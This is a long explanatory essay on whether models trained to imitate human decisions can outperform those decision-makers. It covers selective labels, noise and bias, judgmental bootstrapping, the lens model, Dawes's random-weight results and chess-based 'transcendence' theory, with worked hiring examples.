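# Can models trained on past human decisions outperform the decision-makers whose choices they copy?

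## What does it mean for a model to beat the people it copies?

Organisations record their staff's choices, such as which applicants a recruiter interviewed, which defendants a bail judge released, or which papers an editor accepted. A model fitted to such a record predicts what the staff would choose in a new case, and the organisation can use the predictions to rank new cases or choose among them. The model may be a weighted sum of a few test scores or a large language model. Here, a judge is anyone whose decisions the model is trained on, including a recruiter or a chess player. Cues are the recorded features of a case that both the judge and the model can use, such as an applicant's grades. Judges often have information beyond the cues. For example, *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a doctor may look at a test result that has just come in, while the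 model has only the medical record.

A model trained to copy people's decisions can outperform those people, even though its training score measures only agreement with their past choices. A model with the highest possible score would repeat every mistake in the record. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models to predict the next move in online chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always took the move to which they gave the highest probability. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, trace the general finding to a 1970 study by Goldberg, in which a model of experts' predictions did better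 than the experts.

### The target and the criterion

The argument that a model cannot outperform the people it copies conflates two measurements. The training target is what the model learns to reproduce, in this case the judge's decision. The criterion is what the judge was trying to get right, which requires a measurement separate from the decision.

Suppose a firm hires 500 trainees from 1,000 written applications. A recruiter reads each application and accepts or rejects it. The criterion is whether the applicant would do the job well, and 500 of the 1,000 would. The recruiters accept 350 of the 500 good applicants and 150 of the 500 poor ones, so they are right about 700 people and wrong about 300.

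A model that agrees with all 1,000 decisions is also right about 700. Now take a model that agrees with 900 of them. It too has to fill 500 places, so it must leave out 50 people whom the recruiters took and bring in 50 whom they turned away. If every swap replaces a poor trainee with a good one, the model is right about 800 applicants. If every swap goes the other way, it is right about 600. And if the swaps are blind, about 35 of the 50 people who drop out are good, against about 15 of the 50 who come in, and the model ends at 660. With two options per case the general rule is:

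accuracy of the model = accuracy of the judges + share of cases where the model departs from a wrong decision − share of cases where it departs from a right one

The model therefore outperforms the recruiters if more than half of its departures from their decisions correct mistakes. Because the recruiters are right 70% of the time, departures made at random would correct mistakes only 30% of the time, so the model has to depart selectively. Its rate of agreement with the recruiters doesn't show whether it has done so, because the model that is right about 800 people and the model that is right about 600 both agree with them 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues also distinguish agreement with human labels from accuracy against an unobserved true answer, and they criticize many benchmarks for confusing the two. A benchmark that treats human labels as the truth lowers a model's score each time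 the model corrects a human error.

A model can be better than another at predicting people's choices but worse at identifying the correct answer. *HumanDec* (2026) compared image models trained on the categories people chose with models trained on the correct categories, in 36 pairings. The models trained on human choices were better at predicting new human choices in 32 pairings, and the other four were too close to call. The models trained on the correct categories were more accurate in 22 pairings, those trained on human choices were more accurate in two, and 12 were too close to call. Part of what the models trained on human choices learned was which errors people make, which helps predict people's choices but doesn't help classify images correctly.

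Training a model to predict what a person wrote down can push it past that person when the entries depend on the thing observed. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about AI risk, imagines a model that has to predict each position of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe wrote in his journal. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but a model that captured them would predict his entries better. A recruiter's rejection, however, depends on the recruiter's opinion. A model that reported how each applicant would turn out would mispredict 300 of the 1,000 decisions, and training on those decisions would push it away from the truth in the cases where the recruiters were wrong.

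### Noise and shared bias

Whether a model differs from the judges it copies in the cases they get wrong depends a good deal on what kind of mistakes they make. Noise is error that varies from judge to judge or from day to day and averages out over many decisions. Shared bias is error that most judges make in the same direction on the same kind of case, so averaging does not remove it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared.

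Suppose three recruiters score the same applicant, who has no degree and whose later work would merit 7 out of 10. They give 3, 5 and 7. Their average error is −2, so the squared bias is 4. The variance of the scores around their average of 5 is about 2.7, which is the squared noise. Together these make a mean squared error of about 6.7. Averaging the three scores removes the noise but leaves the bias, so the squared error falls to 4. A model fitted to many such scores does roughly the same. It learns to give this applicant a 5, and if the recruiters mark down everyone without a degree, it learns to do that too.

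Organisations can badly underestimate their noise. In Kahneman's example, executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but the actual figure was about 55%. People can detect noise only by comparing several judgments of the same case. Ordinary records make this hard because they often hold only one expert's decision per case, as De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) note in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. They propose learning from experts where the experts are consistent, but warn that the consistency may itself come from a shared mistaken belief.

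### Four kinds of label

The recruiters' decisions are only one of the things the firm could train on.

| Label | Who produces it | For what purpose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision label (accepted or rejected) | A judge doing the job | To settle a real case | Whether the choice was right |
| Outcome label (did the job well or badly) | Whoever tracks the chosen cases afterwards | To learn how they turned out | Everyone the judges turned away |
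| Composite label (accepted and then did well, or anything else) | Whoever builds the training set | To have a yes or no for every case | The difference between failing and never getting a chance |
| Preference label (this item is better than that one) | A rater who compares items | To train a model | What would happen if someone acted on the choice |

In the trainee example, the firm has a decision label for all 1,000 applicants but an outcome label only for the 500 it hired, of whom 350 do well. It never finds out that 150 of the rejected applicants would also have done well, so it could not calculate the figure of 700 right decisions. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for the cases that the decision-makers selected. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the standard example from bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only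 if the judge releases that defendant. The problem is most serious when someone wants to test a replacement for the decision-makers, because the firm has no results for the 50 rejected applicants whom the model would hire. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the evaluation data come from the decision system that one is trying to improve.

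Missing outcomes for rejected applicants are a bigger problem when the decision-maker had information that the model lacks, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) stresses. For example, a recruiter might meet some applicants at a careers fair and accept the impressive ones despite their weak applications. If those people do well, then in the record weak applications will appear to predict good work, and the model will predict good work from other applicants with weak applications, whom no recruiter has met.

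Outcome labels may also be poor stand-ins for the criterion. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of an employer who cares about job performance but has only supervisors' reviews. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child abuse hotline, where the staff want to know whether a child is at risk. Models for such hotlines predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home, but many children at risk need some other kind of help.

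The composite label fills the gaps by counting every rejected case as a failure. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020), a company hiring software engineers marked a candidate as positive in its training data only if the candidate got an interview and then an offer. For the trainee firm, this label gives 350 positives and 650 negatives, and 150 of the negatives are good applicants the firm rejected. The choice of label also affects fairness. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) uses a model of police searches to show that an algorithm trained on decision labels or composite labels inherits the officers' bias against a group, while training on outcomes among the people searched can reverse it.

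Preference labels differ from records of past decisions mainly in why they exist. A recruiter makes a decision to fill a post, and the training data are a by-product, whereas a rater picks the better of two answers only to produce training data. The people running a labeling project can have several raters label the same item, which lets them measure noise that can't be seen when each case has only one decision.

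### Which people does the model beat?

People who claim that a model "outperforms humans" often don't say which humans they mean. Suppose the trainee firm has three recruiters. If each read all 1,000 applications, they would judge 750, 700 and 650 of the applicants correctly. In practice, each application goes to one of the three at random.

The lowest meaningful standard is to beat the average judge. Xu and colleagues define this judge as an annotator picked at random for each case, whose accuracy is the average of the individual accuracies. Here that average is 70%, which is also the expected accuracy of the firm's record. Zhang and colleagues use the term "transcendence" only for a model that beats the best judge, who is right 75% of the time.

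A committee of the three recruiters can be harder to beat than any one of them. Suppose all three read every application and decide by majority, and assume for now that their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.65, or about 0.341, and exactly two are right with probability about 0.444. The majority therefore judges about 785 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, compared with 750 for the best recruiter. A model that judges 730 correctly beats the average recruiter by 30 applicants but loses to the committee by 55. A model that judges 760 correctly beats the best recruiter but still loses to the committee.

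The committee leads because the recruiters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that their errors overlap, so that the middle recruiter makes all the best one's mistakes and some others, and the weakest makes all the middle one's mistakes and some others. Then the majority is wrong exactly when the middle recruiter is wrong, and the committee's score drops to 700. The model still scores 730, so it now beats the committee.

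A model can also be compared with the institution whose record it learned. That record may pool reviewers, revisions and decades of decisions, and it can contain more than any committee a researcher could assemble. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained language models to sort short research pitches into four tiers. In management research, they compared the models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members, counting an answer as correct if it matched the tier of the journal that had published the underlying paper. The best model scored 59.2%, compared with 41.6% for the experts' majority vote and 25% for guessing. The model therefore beat a committee, though a small one with only about three ratings per pitch. It could not have beaten the journals on this test, because their own decisions were the answer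 key and so they score 100% by construction. Gong and colleagues accordingly call the tier a proxy for the field's evaluation and do not claim that it is true quality. Testing whether a model judges research better than the journals do requires a criterion that the journals did not produce.

### From a probability to a selection

Most models of decisions output more than a yes or no. For each applicant, the trainee firm's model gives the probability that a recruiter would accept. The firm can rank applicants by this probability and take the top 500, which is the number it needs. If the recruiters were unusually generous in the years on record, every probability may be too high and a cut-off at 0.5 would let in too many people, but the top 500 stay the same as long as the order does.

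The ranking is also more detailed than any single decision behind it. When each application goes to a random recruiter, a well-fitted probability of 0.9 means that recruiters would accept such an application about nine times in ten. Sorting by probability is therefore close to sorting by the votes of a large committee of recruiters. But this is the probability that an applicant would be accepted, not that they would do the job well. Good applicants whom every recruiter would reject get a probability near zero and go to the bottom of the list.

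A fixed number of places also changes how selections are scored. The natural measure is the share of good cases among those selected, which computer scientists call precision at *k*, where *k* is the number of places. The recruiters' 500 trainees include 350 good ones, a precision of 70%. The model that is right about 730 applicants selects 365 good trainees for the same number of places, a precision of 73%. With only ten places, only the first ten names count, and a model could choose those better than the recruiters even if it did worse over the whole list.

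Some organisations want a model to rank candidates but not to select them. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a CV sorter, starts with the example of academic hiring, where a small committee may have to read well over a hundred applications. The committee usually reads them in alphabetical order or order of arrival, so a strong candidate can come up last, when the readers are tired. A sorter that only changes the reading order leaves the decision with the committee. The audit also found that, on one pool of CVs, precision at *k* did not distinguish a model of relevance from a program that counted words, so a good score for the top of a list means little unless it is compared with the score of a crude baseline.

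## How can a model of one judge be more accurate than the judge?

A recruiter who reads the same application on two days may score it differently each time. A formula fitted to that recruiter's scores always gives the application the same score, and that consistency alone can make the formula more accurate than the recruiter. Psychologists use the term judgmental bootstrapping for replacing a judge with a statistical model of that judge's past judgments. It is unrelated to the statistical resampling method called the bootstrap.

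The judge first rates a set of cases, each described by the same numerical cues. A linear regression then finds the cue weights that best reproduce those ratings. The weighted sum of the cues then replaces the judge's ratings, for both old and new cases. No step uses the outcome being predicted, so a firm can build and use the model without learning how its trainees turned out.

Suppose the regression gives this formula for one recruiter, with grades and test scores measured in standard deviations from the average applicant:

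score = 5 + 1.2 × grades + 0.8 × test score

Two applicants are average on both cues. The recruiter gave one a 6 on Monday morning and the other a 4 on Friday afternoon, but the formula gives both a 5. The regression estimates the weights from all the ratings together, so the recruiter's day-to-day inconsistencies mostly cancel out. The formula keeps the recruiter's policy, meaning the weight they usually give each cue, so it gives grades too much weight if the recruiter usually does.

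### The lens model equation

Researchers in this field usually measure accuracy by validity, the correlation between the ratings and the criterion. Validity is 1 if the ratings follow the criterion perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. It ignores any bias that is the same for every case, which is reasonable when the firm only needs a ranking.

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, treats the judge's rating and the criterion as two separate functions of the same cues. In 1964 researchers derived an equation from it that splits a judge's validity into parts:

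r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- *r* is the judge's validity.
- *Re* is the correlation between the criterion and the weighted sum of the cues that predicts it best. It measures how predictable the task is.
- *Rs* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum of the cues that predicts them best. It measures how closely the judge sticks to a linear policy.
- *G* is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the best proportions.
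- *C* is the correlation between the two remainders, that is, between what the cues leave unexplained in the ratings and what they leave unexplained in the criterion.

The equation follows from splitting both the ratings and the criterion into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. If both variables are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted part of the ratings has a standard deviation of Rs and the remainder has one of √(1−Rs²). For the criterion, Re replaces Rs. Regression leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with the cues, so neither remainder correlates with either predicted part. The overall correlation is therefore the sum of G·Re·Rs, which comes from the predicted parts, and the equation's second term, which comes from the remainders.

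The model of the judge consists of the predicted part of the ratings and nothing else. Its covariance with the criterion is G·Re·Rs. Dividing by its standard deviation, Rs, gives a validity of G·Re. The model therefore escapes the penalty for inconsistency but also loses whatever the judge's remainder contributed. It beats the judge when

G·Re·(1−Rs) > C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

or, solved for C, when

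C < G·Re/√(1−Re²) × √((1−Rs)/(1+Rs))

For a recruiter with G = 0.9, Re = 0.6 and Rs = 0.8, the first term of the equation is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432. The two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the second term is 0.48 × C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter's validity is 0.432 + 0.048 = 0.48. The model's validity is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the model is more accurate. The two are equally accurate at C = 0.225, and the recruiter is more accurate above that. A recruiter with C = 0.3, perhaps because they had met many of the applicants, would have a validity of about 0.58.

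The model's advantage is smaller when the recruiter is more consistent. If Rs is 0.95 and C is still 0.1, the recruiter's accuracy is about 0.538, compared with 0.54 for the model. The value of C at which the two are equally accurate falls to about 0.11.

Rs is often called consistency, which is slightly misleading because a recruiter can apply a rule without fail and still have an Rs below 1. This happens if the recruiter counts good grades only when the test score is also good, since no weighted sum reproduces that rule exactly. The regression discards the part of the rule it can't reproduce, along with the recruiter's day-to-day inconsistency. C shows whether the discarded part made the recruiter more accurate. If it was pure noise, C is zero and the model is at least as accurate as the recruiter.

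### Clinicians and an admissions committee

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. They read the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, each made up of 11 scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality test. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and all had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. The clinicians rated how psychotic each profile looked on an 11-step scale. The task should have suited people better than formulas, because clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores mattered and that adding them up would miss it.

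The average clinician had a validity of 0.28 and the average model had 0.31. The averages for the separate terms were G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08. Since C was above zero, the clinicians knew something that the linear models missed, but it raised their accuracy by less than their inconsistency lowered it. Of the 29 models, 25 beat the clinician they copied. The largest gain was 0.07, and no clinician beat their own model by more than about 0.01.

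The models were also usually more accurate than the judges on patients whose profiles had not been used to fit them. When Goldberg fitted each model to half the profiles and tested it on the other half, the model was more accurate than its judge in 86% of the comparisons. With only 86 profiles for fitting and 775 for testing, the figure was 72%.

The best clinician had a validity of 0.39, well above the average model. The most accurate model reached 0.43, but someone without the diagnoses could not have known which model that was. Goldberg found that a clinician's Rs did not predict their accuracy. Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings gave a validity of 0.35, which also beat the average model, but fitting a regression to those averages lowered it to 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the noise, so the regression had less to remove, and it still discarded the useful parts of the ratings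 that it could not capture.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes Dawes's earlier study of graduate admissions, which used the ratings of a real admissions committee. In 1969, faculty in the University of Oregon's psychology department rated 111 students the department had admitted between 1964 and 1967. They used a five-point scale that ran from "outstanding" down to having dropped out in academic difficulty. The cues were each student's Graduate Record Examination score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their undergraduate college.

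The committee's average rating correlated 0.19 with the later faculty ratings. The model of the committee reached 0.25, and a regression fitted to the faculty ratings reached 0.38 on students not used to fit it. Because the committee's rating scale had changed from year to year, Dawes could calculate its correlation for only 23 of the 111 students, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.24 to 0.56. The study also covers only students whom the committee admitted, so the selective-labels problem applies here too.

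Larger student samples gave clearer results. At the University of Illinois, 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten cues, including test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.50 for their models, and every model was more accurate than the student it copied. When 41 students at Oregon made the same predictions, the average correlation was 0.37 for the students and 0.43 for their models.

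Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the models of them 72%. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so a few extreme firms could dominate a weighted sum. When he rescaled the ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. The officers' apparent advantage had come largely from a poor choice of scale for the ratios. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

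### How large is the gain?

*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) combined the lens model with data from many studies and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. On that view, a firm can use bootstrapping even when it has no outcomes to check the model against.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results from 259 task settings in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The average validity was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for their models. With G, Re and Rs at their average values, all close to 0.8, C would have to exceed about 0.35 for the judge to be more accurate than the model, but it averaged 0.05.

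The gain was smaller for judges with more expertise, averaging 0.11 for novices, 0.05 for people with some training and 0.01 for experts. Experts had an average C of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. Given the experts' other values, the model and the judge would be equally accurate at a C of about 0.23, so what the experts knew beyond the linear model nearly made up for their inconsistency.

Much of this evidence comes from settings that favor the model. Of the 259 settings, 208 were laboratory experiments, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed C was zero when an experimental paper did not report it. In most studies, the experimenter gave the judge a fixed list of cues, so the judge had no chance to notice anything else. When judges had to find or infer the cues themselves, the average C rose from 0.03 to 0.13 and the gain fell from 0.10 to 0.05. A recruiter who interviews applicants is closer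 to that situation than one who reads a row of numbers. The gains are also somewhat overstated because most were not measured on new cases.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which judges got feedback or a chance to learn, reasoning that people making real decisions rarely get any. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks. The average gain was 0.07, and the models did better than the judges in 42 tasks. The last column of the table shows their corrected estimates for the 44 tasks where they could adjust for statistical artifacts such as measurement error.

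| Field | Tasks | Average gain in validity | 95% interval | Gain after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Other | 13 | 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.26 |
| All | 52 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 | 0.23 |

The differences between fields are not reliable. Medicine has the smallest gain before correction and the largest after it. The uncorrected figure for psychology depends on one study in which eight students predicted other students' test scores, with gains of up to 0.73. Without that study, the psychology average would be about 0.02. The difference between experts and novices is also unreliable. Before correction, the gain was 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices, but after correction it was larger for experts,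 at 0.22 against 0.17. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the gain depends on the field or the judge's expertise. A cautious reading is that a model of one judge usually beats that judge by a small margin, which may be close to zero for experts.

### Would any weights do?

In 1971 Dawes argued that the model is more accurate because judges follow valid principles poorly, and the model extracts those principles. He withdrew this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), writing "I was wrong." Comparing a judge with a model of that judge can't show that the judge's weights are good. The model may have learned good weights, or it may be more accurate just because it applies some set of weights the same way every time.

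To separate the two, Dawes had a research assistant build models with random weights. They scaled each cue so that a higher value should mean a better outcome, for example by reversing a cue that counts against a student, and had the computer draw a random positive weight for each one. They built 10,000 models for each of five data sets, and also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average validities and, for comparison, includes a regression fitted to the criterion and tested on new cases.

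| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
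| Value of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights beat the judges in four of the five data sets and tied with them in the fifth. They also beat the models of the judges in three. Equal weights beat both the judges and their models in all five.

Random weights do so well because a weighted sum changes little when its weights change. Suppose one judge counts cue Y double and another counts cue X double. They disagree about which cue matters more, but if the cues are uncorrelated, their totals, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, still correlate 0.80. The totals are closer still when the cues are positively correlated, as grades and test scores usually are. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum" because validity hardly changes near the best weights. A judge who knows roughly what matters therefore ends up with a model close to the best one, and so do most random draws.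 Equal weights do better than the average random draw because using them amounts to averaging all the random models, which cancels out the random differences in their weights.

Equal weights even predicted the criterion better than the regression in three of the four data sets that allow the comparison. Regression needs a lot of data to estimate its weights, and Dawes suggests at least 15 to 20 cases per cue before it predicts new cases better than equal weights do. The Illinois data had nine students per cue, while the clinical data, where the regression was much more accurate, had 78 patients per cue.

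Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test on real hiring data. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. They rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. The criterion was a supervisor's rating of job performance. Yu and Kuncel compared the psychologists' overall ratings with scores made by weighting the seven ratings randomly, using either one set of weights for all the candidates or a new set for each.

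| Sample | Psychologists | One random set for everyone | A new random set for each candidate | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, 231 candidates | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Company B, 195 candidates | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Company B, 421 candidates | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Redrawing the weights for each candidate roughly halved their validity, although the weights were no worse on average, so the loss came from inconsistency alone. The psychologists at Company B did about as well as someone who changed the weights with every candidate. Part of their apparent inconsistency may reflect differences between psychologists, since each sample pooled the ratings of 23 to 30 of them, and some may have been stricter than others. There was too little data to measure each psychologist separately.

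### What is left of the judge's expertise?

The random models still depend on human knowledge, because somebody had to decide that grades and test scores matter and that higher is better. Dawes argues that expertise lies in knowing what to look for, and that people are bad at combining what they find. In his best example, a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings were practically unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did predict survival. Yu and Kuncel's random-weight models also depended on experts, because they added up the psychologists' own ratings of each candidate.

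A model that beats its judge may therefore have learned only which cues matter and in which direction. Testing whether it has also learned how much each cue matters requires comparing it with random or equal weights on the same cues. In the clinical data, the models of the judges beat random weights by only 0.01, which is little evidence that they learned useful weights from the clinicians. The models did better in the ellipse experiment, where people had learned the values of shapes from feedback after every trial, scoring 0.89 against 0.84 for random weights. Even there, equal weights beat the models, but they were the correct weights because the formula behind the values treated the ellipses' three features symmetrically. Camerer also compared models of judges with equal weights but did not establish general conditions under which one beats the other.

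The random-weights result needs a short list of cues whose direction everyone knows in advance, and Dawes's data sets had between three and eleven cues. It also weakens when the cues are negatively correlated, because the weights then decide which of two conflicting cues prevails. Nobody can write down such a list for a chess position or the text of an application, and a model that copies people has to learn from their choices what to look at. Random weights would be useless there, so beating the judge would be better evidence that the model had learned something from that judge's choices. These early studies can't show how much a model can learn this way, because their researchers had already chosen the cues.

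### Predicting where there are no outcomes

Bootstrapping is most useful where a firm has no outcomes to learn from, for instance when it opens its first shop in a new country. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, tested bootstrapping with 1,440 people in the United States. The participants estimated the average high temperature in each month for one city in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. They got no feedback. Half could first look at a model's temperatures for an American city of their choice and adjust from there.

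The researchers then replaced each person's 12 estimates for a city with a smooth curve fitted to them. This reduced the average error by 0.75°F for people working alone and by 0.63°F for those who had seen a model's temperatures. The improvement was largest for southern cities, smaller for other foreign cities and not clearly different from zero for American ones. It was also small compared with the average error, which was 16.1°F for people working alone. Seeing the temperatures of an American city helped much more, reducing the average error to 12.7°F.

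Each curve used a single cue, the month, and smoothed out the bumps in one person's guesses about one city. Replacing each estimate with the average of the same person's estimates for the months before and after worked about as well. The experiment shows that smoothing improves people's estimates in unfamiliar cases. A curve fitted to someone's guesses about Lima can't predict temperatures in Sydney, so the experiment isn't evidence that a model of a judge carries over from one population to another.

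Smoothing can't fix a mistaken belief that shapes all of a person's estimates. January is summer in southern cities such as Sydney, and Hardy and colleagues suspected that some participants would not know this. Someone who expects a hot July there will produce 12 estimates that rise and fall at the wrong time of year, and the curve fitted to them will do the same.

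## How can a model trained on many people beat the best of them?

If one person doesn't know that July is winter in Sydney but most others do, a model trained on all their estimates can avoid that person's mistake. Most records of decisions combine many people's judgments, and a model trained on such a record can sometimes outperform every one of those people. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence. They developed a theory of when it can happen and tested it on chess.

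### Copying the average

In the theory, each expert has a certain probability of choosing each option in each case, and an expert picked at random decides the case. With *k* experts, the probability that the record shows option *y* for case *x* is the average

f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k

where f₁(y|x) is the probability that expert 1 chooses *y*, and so on. Training a language model means minimizing cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model's probabilities fit the data. Cross-entropy is lowest when those probabilities equal the averages above, so a model that fits perfectly learns the average of the experts. If the trainee firm's three recruiters would accept a certain kind of application with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the model learns a probability of 0.6.

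The firm could sample from the model, accepting six in ten of these applications at random. Proposition 1 of the theory is that a model used like this can't beat the best expert. Sampling from the average has the same effect as picking a recruiter at random for each application and doing what that recruiter would do. The model's expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best of them. If the recruiters judge 750, 700 and 650 of 1,000 applicants correctly, the model will get about 700 right.

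### Turning the average into a vote

The same model can do better under the most-likely-choice rule, which always takes the option with the highest probability. Users of a language model can get close to this rule by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. At temperature τ, the usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 stay the same. At a temperature of 0.5, they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 0.001 practically all the probability goes to the first option.

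The model's probabilities are averages over the experts, so its most likely option is the one that would get the most votes if the experts voted many times. Proposition 2 shows that the most-likely-choice rule beats the best expert if and only if sampling does so at every temperature below some level. It does not establish whether the rule beats the best expert, but Propositions 3 and 4 describe two situations in which it does.

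Proposition 3 concerns a single expert who knows the best option but sometimes picks at random. For example, a recruiter who decides at random 40% of the time gets half of those decisions right by luck, so the recruiter has an 80% chance of deciding correctly on each application. A model that always picks the more likely decision is therefore never wrong. Judgmental bootstrapping removes noise in the same way, but it uses a weighted sum of cues, while the model in the theory can learn any pattern.

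Proposition 4 concerns specialists. Suppose three chess players each know the best move in a different third of all positions, and elsewhere pick at random from four moves that include the best one. In any position, one player knows the best move and the other two guess, so averaged over the three players, the best move has a probability of 1/2 and each of the three wrong moves has a probability of 1/6. The most-likely-choice rule therefore finds the best move in every position, while each player alone finds it half the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4).

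When there are more than two options, the best one can be the most common choice without having a majority. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who both choose badly most of the time, but in different ways. Say each plays the best move 40% of the time, and otherwise one makes blunder A and the other makes blunder B. Averaged across the two experts, the best move has 40% and each blunder has 30%, so a model that picks the most common move plays the best one.

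The theory makes the strong assumptions that data are unlimited, the model fits them perfectly, every expert faces the same kinds of cases, and chance alone determines who decides which case. A real firm might send applications from the north to one office and applications from the south to another. The vote on a northern application then comes only from the northern recruiters, who may be better or worse than the rest. Limited data also make the vote less reliable. If recruiters are right 60% of the time about some kind of application and the record holds 25 such decisions, the majority will be wrong about 15% of the time. In chess, games rarely share a position after about move 15, so the model has no votes to count for a later position. It has to learn which positions are alike and pool the moves that people played in them.

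### How often is the majority right?

With two options, such as accepting or rejecting an applicant, a simple rule gives the accuracy of a perfectly fitted copy. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly chosen judge decides a particular case correctly. The copy takes the more common decision, so it is right if *p* is above one half and wrong if *p* is below it. Across all cases:

accuracy of the average judge = average of *p*

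accuracy of the copy = share of cases in which *p* is above 1/2

Suppose the recruiters are right 80% of the time about 800 of the 1,000 applicants, and 30% of the time about the other 200. Their average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%. The copy is right about all of the 800 and wrong about all of the other 200, so it scores 80%. It corrects the recruiters' 160 wrong decisions in the first group and overturns their 60 right ones in the second, for a net gain of 100 correct decisions.

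Whether a score of 80% counts as transcendence depends on how much the recruiters differ. The copy outperforms the best recruiter if that person is right 75% of the time, but not if they are right 85% of the time. It can't follow the best recruiter, because the record doesn't identify that person and every recruiter's decisions count equally.

The average judge's accuracy is a poor guide to the copy's. If recruiters are right 70% of the time about every applicant, the copy is right 100% of the time. If they are always right about 70% of the applicants and always wrong about the rest, the copy scores 70%, the same as the recruiters. In the worst case, they are always right about 40% of the applicants and right slightly less than half the time about the others. Their average is still about 70%, but the copy scores only 40%.

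### A ranking needs less than a majority

A firm that hires from the top of a ranked list can choose well even if most recruiters would reject every strong applicant. Suppose the cues divide the applicants into 500 strong and 500 weak ones, and recruiters accept 12% of the strong and 8% of the weak. A rule that copies the recruiters' most likely choice would reject all 1,000. But if the firm sorts the applicants by their predicted chance of acceptance, all the strong applicants come first. The recruiters accept 60 strong and 40 weak applicants, a precision of 60%, while the first 100 names on the list are all strong, a precision of 100%.

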